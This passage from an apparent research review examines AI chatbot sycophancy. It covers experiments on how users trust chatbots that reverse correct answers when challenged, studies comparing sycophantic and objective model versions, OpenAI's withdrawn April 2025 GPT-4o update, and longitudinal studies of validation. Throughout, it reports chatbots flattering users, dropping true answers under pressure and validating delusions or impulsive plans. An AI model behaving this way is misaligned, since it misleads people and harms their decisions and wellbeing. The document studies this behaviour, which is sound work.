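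Kim and colleagues then gave 308 people written answers from a fictional chatbot. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. All the contradictory explanations accompanied wrong answers, so this doubt was useful. But when a chatbot drops a right answer, the same reaction could make users doubt something true. The experiment also didn't test answers changed after an objection, because each contradiction occurred within a single reply that nobody had challenged.

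*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence that a changed answer can look good. Its 120 participants chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot later corrected the claim. On seven-point scales, participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when the expert did. Its expertise ratings followed the same pattern (5.52, 4.78 and 4.72). Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty.

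Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. But every participant saw an error and rated Drew's credibility afterwards, so their comparison shows only that self-correction did less damage than correction by someone else. Drew also corrected a real mistake and gave evidence, without the user having objected. An unwarranted reversal looks like such a correction, so a user who can't tell them apart might give it the same credit.

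When people change their minds, observers also respond to the reasons for the change. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, found that investors were more impressed by entrepreneurs who backed down when the evidence was against them, although most entrepreneurs did not back down. Leary, Diebels and colleagues found that people who readily accept that they might be wrong were less inclined to accuse politicians who changed their attitudes of "flip-flopping". Such people may also be more forgiving of chatbots that change their answers, but neither study involved a chatbot.

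Refusing to change an answer also has risks. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* reports that people in the 83-participant experiment described earlier criticised the chatbot that opposed their opinions for being rigid. A chatbot that repeats its answer without addressing the objection could lose trust even when it is right.

### Apologies and trust repair

In research on how to regain trust after a failure, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that when a robot failed to grasp an object, people trusted it more if it showed awareness of the failure. A chatbot's apology sends a similar signal, but if the chatbot has dropped a correct answer because the user objected, the apology wrongly implies that the answer was a mistake.

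Mou and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that apologies usually help after a failure of competence but may backfire after a breach of integrity. A chatbot that apologises for getting Rome wrong presents the episode as a failure of competence. A user who later looks at a map may conclude that the chatbot gave in to the objection, which is closer to a breach of integrity, and another apology could then make matters worse.

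*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore trust in robots as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise did more harm than a simpler repair. A chatbot that apologises at every objection will lose whatever goodwill its apologies earn. Users may also doubt that it can improve. In two studies covered by *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, patients felt that AI systems, unlike people, could not learn from their mistakes.

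It isn't known how a reversal affects later reliance on a chatbot. When participants in the earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues received feedback, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, but only 35% on the fourth. They could learn from its record because it defended one answer each time. A chatbot that reverses itself on a two-option question has given both answers, so the user can remember it giving the correct one, and feedback may do less to show how unreliable it is.

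### What a good response to an objection contains

A good response starts with a fresh check of the question, and announcing a check is not enough. In one of Huang and Zhang's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had traced a calculation through 54 steps to a correct conclusion. When the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating but showed no recalculation, and gave a new value that was wrong.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested a way to make a model's answer depend less on the user's view. Before giving a final answer, the model had to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite or had suggested nothing. This brought the effect of the user's suggestion close to zero in most of the six models, whereas a plain instruction not to be sycophantic made some of them worse. They tested the method on debate questions that already included the user's suggestion, so it may work differently when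 the model has already answered.

The response should also give a reason the user can examine, although reasons can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had 25 people per condition, the answers participants accepted were least often wrong when participants had seen points both for and against each answer. A chatbot that keeps its answer should therefore address the best case for the user's view. One that changes its answer should explain what was wrong with the old one, because otherwise the user has no reason to prefer the new one.

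Finally, the response should state how confident the chatbot is, which gives it an option besides holding firm or giving way. In an experiment with 404 people, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found that phrases like "I'm not sure, but…" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Vaguer hedges may go unnoticed. Participants in *But it sounded confident* rated medical advice as confident even when it used tentative wording such as "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". The chatbot should probably say outright that it is unsure and explain why.

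If a user asks whether a chatbot is sure that Rome is farther north than New York, the chatbot could reply that it has compared the latitudes again and is very confident, because Rome is at about 41.9° north and New York is at about 40.7°. It could add that New York's colder winters make the opposite seem likely, but that latitude is only one influence on climate. It could also mention that the user can check the answer on any map with lines of latitude. If the chatbot has no reliable way to check, it should say so and leave the question open.

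## Whether users want more agreement than chatbots already give

A company might lose users if it trained its chatbot to keep correct answers when users object. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. But their experiments compared approval with disapproval. Companies start with a default chatbot that already agrees a good deal, and they decide whether to make it more or less agreeable. Two experiments from 2026 and a failed ChatGPT update from 2025 provide evidence about that choice.

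### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The default version had no added instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement, change its position only for a genuine reason, and skip unnecessary praise. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The "hard-sycophantic" version could never tell users they were wrong.

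The table gives percentages from tests of the four versions without human participants.

| Test | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general knowledge questions, with no user opinion | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct answers after repeated objections | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
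| Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Gave more positive feedback when users said they liked the work (ties excluded) | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |

The instructions barely affected how well the model answered neutral questions but greatly affected whether it kept its answers when challenged. A single "Are you sure?" did much less harm than repeated objections, leading the objective version to make an incorrect change in 4.2% of cases and the hard-sycophantic version in 15.4%.

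The default version was already sycophantic. In one set of two-option opinion questions, where a neutral model would match the user's view about half the time, the default version matched it 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic version. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default version's feedback became more positive at least as often as feedback from the versions told to please them.

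Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM."

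Of the four chatbot versions, the default had the highest average ratings for trust and satisfaction, but neither sycophantic version differed significantly from it on trust, satisfaction or respect. Trust averaged 4.26 for the default and 3.73 for the objective version. After adjustment for the topic and participants' initial views, the gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). The objective version also scored 0.78 points lower than the default on respect and 0.64 lower on satisfaction.

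Trust therefore seems to stop rising at about the default's level of agreement. But with only about 50 users per version, the experiment could have missed a true gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points. The default's score of 4.26 also left little room for improvement on a scale that ends at 5.

The lower ratings for the objective version are hard to interpret because Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately. Their instructions made the objective version brief and direct as well as more willing to disagree, and the sycophantic versions warm as well as agreeable. The objective version lost more on respect than on trust, which might mean that people disliked its manner. But people can also find disagreement itself disrespectful.

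Participants also had no chance to see the objective version's main advantage, its accuracy on factual questions, because they discussed matters of opinion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would still prefer the default after seeing it abandon correct answers.

People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. They became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. That could be a benefit if they had been overconfident, but we can't tell whether they were because these questions have no correct answers.

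In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. People given feedback by the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version. The quality of the final emails, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly. Honest criticism might help more with harder writing, since the emails were simple and 64% of participants described their English as advanced.

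### Sycophantic advice that brings people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied what people do with a chatbot's advice. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect real payments.

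Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without advice, and others after talking for a few minutes with a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one that had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The researchers compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If sycophantic advice makes people more extreme, the gap between these groups should grow.

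| | No chatbot | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The default chatbot gave about five arguments for the user's leaning for every three against it. Even so, its advice brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap did not differ significantly from the gap without advice. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that advice from a chatbot like ChatGPT would push the groups apart.

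A chatbot can favour someone's leaning and still moderate it. In one conversation, the default chatbot told a participant who wanted to keep most of the $1,000 in savings that this made sense, then suggested putting a small portion in the fund for some growth, perhaps an 80/20 split. The participant invested $200. On tasks with a correct answer, the default's advice reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so it seems to have given them useful information as well as encouragement.

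After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, knowing that this choice had a small chance of taking effect. The table shows how ratings changed when the chatbot was more sycophantic and when it used the newer model.

| Outcome | Average | More sycophantic instead of default | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
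|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The drops from added sycophancy are tiny, and the drop in demand is not significant at the 5% level. But the estimates are precise because they draw on roughly 10,000 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for demand runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to almost exactly zero, which practically rules out a gain. This is stronger evidence that users don't want extra agreement than Naveed and Fain's results, which do not rule out a modest benefit. It is less direct evidence about trust, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure trust and someone may return to a chatbot because it is pleasant or convenient.

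These results appear to conflict with those of Ibrahim and coauthors, who had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. But a default chatbot was not among the options, so people could prefer sycophancy to neutrality without wanting more of it than a default chatbot provides.

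How much agreement users want may also depend on the purpose of the conversation. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment appealed to people mainly because it made them feel understood, but someone deciding what to do with money may care more about useful advice.

### Users who expect some flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be sycophantic and correct for it. Suppose two users are deciding how much to invest in a fund. One initially favours $700 and the other $300. Without sycophancy, the chatbot would recommend $500 to both, but it shifts its advice $100 toward each user's initial view, so it recommends $600 to the first user and $400 to the second.

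A user who expects this shift can undo it. The first user subtracts $100, the second adds $100, and both recover the honest estimate of $500. If they give that estimate as much weight as their own views, they settle on $600 and $400. The gap between them shrinks from $400 to $200, just as it would with an honest adviser.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the general result is

change in the gap = *w* × [2(*β* − *b*) − *g*]

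where *g* is the initial gap, *w* is the weight users give the advice, *β* is the actual shift toward each user's view, and *b* is the shift they expect. The table applies this to the two investors.

| Actual shift | Expected shift | First user invests | Second user invests | Gap (initially $400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| $100 | $100 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| $200 | $100 | $650 | $350 | $300 |
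| $100 | $0 | $650 | $350 | $300 |
| $300 | $0 | $750 | $250 | $500 |

Only unexpected sycophancy changes the outcome. This could explain why the default chatbot brought people much closer together than the more sycophantic one, which went beyond what they were used to. It could also explain why the default's advice brought frequent AI users closer together than it did people who used AI less than weekly, since frequent users have had more chances to learn what to expect.

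The experiment doesn't show that people make this correction. Even users who expect no sycophancy can move closer together if the shift is small compared with the gap between them (fourth row). Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much sycophancy they expected, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

The results of the warning banner described earlier also count against the explanation. The banner should have made people discount the chatbot's approval, but it did not reliably change how they judged their conflicts. Users can correct for a chatbot's agreement only if its advice still depends on the evidence. If a chatbot endorses $700 to one user and $300 to another without making its own estimate, neither user can work out an estimate from its answer.

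If people do expect some agreement from a chatbot, that agreement is weak evidence of competence, which is another reason for trust to level off. But a chatbot with a predictable slant can still be useful to them, just as a reader can learn from a newspaper whose politics they know.

### The comparison with 102 other models

Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether the default chatbot was unusually restrained, because if it was, the experiment would be weak evidence about other products. They sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 74% were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

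Sycophancy also showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that companies could make models much more sycophantic but choose not to, perhaps because models are already close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

The comparison covers only first replies to messages about economic decisions, and the same models may be more sycophantic about personal conflicts. The models also had no information about the person beyond the opening message, whereas consumer chatbots may have access to earlier conversations. OpenAI has said that such memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

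### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous version. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

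Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

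Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided that users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the sycophancy problem before the release.

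Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, then spent about 24 hours restoring an earlier version of the model.

In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The later statement describes more serious problems than flattery. The model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI therefore had both safety and public relations reasons for the withdrawal.

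Some users clearly lost trust in ChatGPT because it became too agreeable, but the complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not be typical. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes figures for trust or usage after the release, and the decision to withdraw the update doesn't show whether the average user trusted ChatGPT less, more or about the same.

The A/B test is also weak evidence that people wanted more flattery, because the new version of the model differed from the old one in more than its agreeableness. Users may have come back because the new version remembered more about them or was better at some tasks. But OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which suggests that flattery was at least part of the appeal.

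The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, a group that included the restored version. Users had not complained about that version on the same scale. The episode suggests that users will tolerate more flattery than a typical chatbot gives, but only up to a point.

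### What companies gain and lose

Trust and approval seem to level off rather than fall when chatbots agree more than they do by default. Naveed and Fain found no detectable change in trust, and Conlon and Schwardmann found falls in approval too small for most users to notice. Larger falls seem to require something more, such as flattery obvious enough to mock, or a chance for users to see that the chatbot has endorsed a wrong answer, as in Carro's experiment with factual questions.

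This pattern gives companies little reason to make chatbots more agreeable. It also gives them a reason not to make chatbots less agreeable, because the objective version lost approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence supports their argument that market forces are not pushing toward greater sycophancy, but it doesn't show that market forces would reduce the sycophancy chatbots already have.

OpenAI's next steps illustrate how reducing sycophancy can put off some users. In August 2025, the company made GPT-5 its default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. They report that experts considered it safer, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest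 competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Averages can also hide a group of users who want much more agreement than the rest. Suppose that added sycophancy raises satisfaction by 0.4 points for 20% of users and lowers it by 0.1 points for the other 80%. The average change is zero, so an experiment that measured only the average would find no demand for more sycophancy. But a company that lets users choose a chatbot's personality could please the 20% without annoying anyone else. OpenAI now offers personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", though a friendly chatbot doesn't necessarily agree more.

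Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. Some of them objected that the newer GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 on average. GPT-4o's devoted users were a tiny minority, but people strongly attached to a chatbot may use it heavily and be willing to pay for it.

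A company might gain from sycophancy even if no user enjoyed agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the company benefits by avoiding scrutiny. The company advertises how reliable its AI is on, say, mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable on tax, and the company wants her to believe it is.

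Suppose a user expects a tax refund of $1,000, and the chatbot finds evidence pointing to $2,000. If the chatbot were as reliable as advertised, it would give that evidence 80% of the weight and answer $1,800. On tax it is less reliable, so it should give the evidence only half the weight, and its honest answer is $1,500. Answers further from the user's expectation are therefore a sign of reliability. If users never check the answers, the company does best by having the chatbot exaggerate. With these numbers, the chatbot would multiply every departure from the user's expectation by √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26, and answer $1,632.

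Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration remains the best policy if users check all answers equally often, although more frequent checking reduces the amount of exaggeration. Sycophancy can become the best policy instead if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt the less reliable model, because its answers are usually further from the truth. Moving its answer closer to what the user expected, for example to $1,300, prevents some checks. That answer is sycophantic because it is closer to the user's view than the evidence warrants.

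This incentive would remain even if more agreement no longer increased users' enjoyment. It should also vary between topics, and disappear where a chatbot is as reliable as its company advertises. But Cheng and Reshidi assume that users know the company's policy for adjusting answers, which real users don't. They also assume that users check surprising answers more often, and do not measure how people check chatbots' answers.

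## Noticing sycophancy and using a sycophantic chatbot repeatedly

When a chatbot says a user's plan for a dog-walking business is promising, the user can't tell whether the chatbot is sycophantic, because the plan may really be promising. Sycophantic agreement doesn't depend on merit, so users can recognise it only by comparing answers, for instance to a good plan and a bad one. Most experiments on trust consist of one conversation about one subject, so they measure how people react to agreement before they have had much chance to find out whether it depends on merit.

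A chatbot's endorsement of a deliberately bad plan can be much stronger evidence of sycophancy than its endorsement of a plan the user believes in. Suppose an honest chatbot would endorse 80% of the plans that users believe in but only 10% of the plans they have deliberately made bad, while a sycophantic chatbot would endorse 90% of both. A user who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is sycophantic should raise this to 11% after it endorses a plan they believe in, and to 50% after it endorses a deliberately bad one. It would take about 19 independent endorsements of plans they believe in to make the user as suspicious as one endorsement of a bad plan.

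Users can also test for sycophancy by describing a quarrel from their own side, then starting a new conversation and describing it as the other person. If the chatbot tells both people they did nothing wrong, it is being sycophantic. But a single test can easily miss sycophancy, since the default model in Naveed and Fain's tests told both sides they were not at fault in only about a quarter of conflicts.

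### How ChatGPT users notice it

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. Many users suspected sycophancy because of ChatGPT's wording, such as replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful" whatever the question. Others relied on what they already knew. One user planning a start-up with ChatGPT deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Some pretended to be a different person.

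Users also compared ChatGPT's answers with books, web searches, older versions of ChatGPT and rival chatbots. Some noticed that it contradicted itself when they phrased a question differently. One had seen it reverse its answers about dental care, medicine and cars, and no longer considered it reliable.

People seem to notice sycophancy more easily over months of ordinary use than in one session. In the debugging experiment described earlier, only seven of 24 students described a sycophancy-related difference between the chatbots. But when Bo and colleagues asked about everyday chatbot use, 12 recalled a chatbot giving inconsistent answers to agree with them. The question may have prompted some of these memories. Neither frequent chatbot use nor familiarity with the subject predicted which students noticed sycophancy during the experiment. But one student said that wrong information is easy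 to spot only in a field you know well.

### Why some users distrust praise and others value it

After noticing sycophancy, many Reddit users tried to reduce it. Some told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and others removed their opinions from their questions. One user advised against saying that you felt unwell after eating a banana and then asking whether bananas are an allergen. This user preferred to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, to avoid hinting at the expected answer. Other users skipped the compliments, switched to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

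These remedies don't always work. One student in Bo and colleagues' study changed ChatGPT's settings to put honesty ahead of validation, but said it still validated everything.

Whether users distrust praise seems to depend on what they want from it. Someone who wants to know if a project is any good learns nothing from a chatbot that praises every project. ChatGPT's encouragement had made one Reddit user confident in a project, but the user then learned that other people considered its people-pleasing a deliberate design choice. The user lost confidence in both the chatbot and their own work, gave up the project, and could no longer tell what was real.

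Someone who wants comfort may value the same praise because it is unconditional. Several users said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. The praise doesn't have to be accurate to help these users, so they may not mind discovering that it is indiscriminate. Others worried about becoming dependent on the validation.

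The posts can't show how often users notice sycophancy, because people who never notice it have no reason to post about it. They also can't show how much anyone's trust changed, since nobody measured it beforehand. Some users may have been wrong to think a chatbot was sycophantic. If ChatGPT praises a story that another chatbot criticises, ChatGPT may be too kind or the other chatbot too harsh.

The percentages from this research, including the 1.3% of discussions that reported a trust problem, are especially uncertain. Noshin and colleagues produced them by counting words, and their search terms included "letter", "press" and "political", which appear in many posts unrelated to sycophancy. They also note that Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than people in general.

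### Growing suspicion or growing attachment

Repeated use might make people suspicious of a sycophantic chatbot. After seeing it approve of everything across several conversations, they would find it less helpful and want to use it less. Alternatively, they might grow attached to a chatbot that always makes them feel understood, and come to prefer it to advisers who sometimes object.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how quickly a user who reasons perfectly should become suspicious of a chatbot. The simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true. In each of 100 rounds, she says which one she favours and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, and 60% of it supports the truth. A sycophantic chatbot sometimes does the same, but otherwise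 reports evidence for the user's stated view, inventing it if necessary.

If the user didn't suspect sycophancy, more frequent sycophancy made her more likely to become at least 99% sure of the false claim. This happened in half of the simulated conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, estimated the rate from its replies and was misled far less. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk declined because the sycophancy became obvious.

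Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made it more dangerous to this informed user, though less dangerous to the unsuspecting one. Chandra and colleagues think that carefully selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy than invented evidence. Their results suggest that users should become suspicious more slowly of a chatbot that flatters occasionally and gets its facts right than of one that flatters constantly.

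Real users may also keep talking to a chatbot after they become suspicious of it. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, yet their delusions continued.

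### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The best experimental evidence on repeated use comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, in which Ibrahim and coauthors report five studies with 3,075 people in total. They used GPT-4o throughout and compared a sycophantic version with a neutral one, which Cheng and colleagues had not done in their experiments on personal conflicts. The researchers made the neutral version by having a language model remove validating phrases from ordinary replies.

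The first three studies tested expectations and single conversations. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They considered emotional support and recognition of their strengths more important from someone close to them than from AI, but wanted information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with a chatbot. The sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), recognition (0.73) and giving them certainty (0.39), but no higher for information.

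In the third study, with 592 participants, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough (0.26).

In the fourth study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's behaviour might be unwise, so that validation could do harm.

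| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot, compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness, mood after the conversation and intention to follow the advice | Higher |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No detectable difference |
| Preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| How much more understood people felt by others than by the chatbot | 0.13 points, instead of 0.56 |
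| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, instead of 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |

People therefore liked being validated and weren't just relieved to avoid criticism. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their social satisfaction fell slightly, but they did not withdraw from others.

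The challenging chatbot questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. Participants felt less understood by it than by the sycophantic one, found it less helpful, felt worse after talking to it and were less inclined to follow its advice. They were also less certain of their own perspective, which may be good when that perspective is unwise.

In the fifth study, described earlier, participants chose between three chatbots, and just over half picked the sycophantic one. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

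The three-week results fit attachment better than suspicion, but the evidence for growing attachment is limited. Participants felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral versions of the chatbot, so some of the rise came from repeated use alone, though it was faster with the sycophantic version. Their other ratings after each conversation stayed level or declined slightly. The greater inclination to ask the sycophantic chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a lasting first impression than a deepening bond.

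*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines how people used sycophantic, balanced and challenging chatbots over three weeks. With all three, people increasingly asked subjective questions about themselves, their relationships and the world. The increase was statistically significant only with the sycophantic chatbot, but the three trends did not differ significantly from each other (p = .99), so sycophancy may not have been the cause.

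People don't become attached to every chatbot they use repeatedly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less about themselves over time.

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and coauthors also gave participants little chance to become suspicious. The questions had no answers that participants could check, and the chatbot forgot each conversation, so they could not ask it to explain an earlier answer. Participants recognised that the sycophantic version was more validating than the others, but they may not have thought the validation was undeserved.

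The paper doesn't report whether people's trust in the chatbot changed, only that the effects were no stronger among people who already trusted AI advice. It also can't show whether people would have returned by choice, because they were paid to complete the sessions. Dropout was similar with all three chatbots.

### Warning users and teaching them to test for it

A warning could make users suspicious even if they don't notice the sycophancy themselves. In the banner experiment described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a stronger label, which added that sycophantic validation harms people's relationships and well-being. It worked no better than the plain warning. Both labels slightly reduced trust, how objective the chatbot seemed, and how likely people were to return to it.

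The labels had little effect on the chatbot's influence, but the experiment can't show that they had none, so the contrast with this loss of trust is less clear than it first appears. The labels lowered people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals include reductions of about 0.2, which would be as large as the loss of moral trust.

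General warnings may fail because people think flattery works only on others. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could make users wrongly think they understand the chatbot, which might lead them to rely on it more. They cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics.

Training in how to question a chatbot has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by how useful they would be in survival scenarios. They ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned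 to leave out their assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

After the training against sycophancy, GPT-4o was much less likely to copy the exact positions of a participant's wrong items, with odds about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But it recommended wrong items from participants' lists about as often as before, and participants' final rankings did not become more accurate. The group that received this training also started with more copying, so part of the improvement may have been a return to a typical level.

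Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of the copying happened because language models tend to repeat what is already in a conversation, not because the model was agreeing with the user. If so, a model may still repeat a wrong answer that a user mentions while asking for criticism. The researchers did not report whether the training changed trust.

### Whether trust falls selectively

A user who learns that a chatbot is sycophantic should give less weight to its agreement but just as much weight to its disagreement. In an example from Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a user is 50% sure of her view and knows that half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic. Evidence for her view should raise her confidence to 60% if it comes from an impartial chatbot, but only to 53% if it comes from this one, which would often have supported her anyway. Evidence against her view should lower her confidence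 to 40% with either chatbot, because a sycophantic reply would not have contradicted her.

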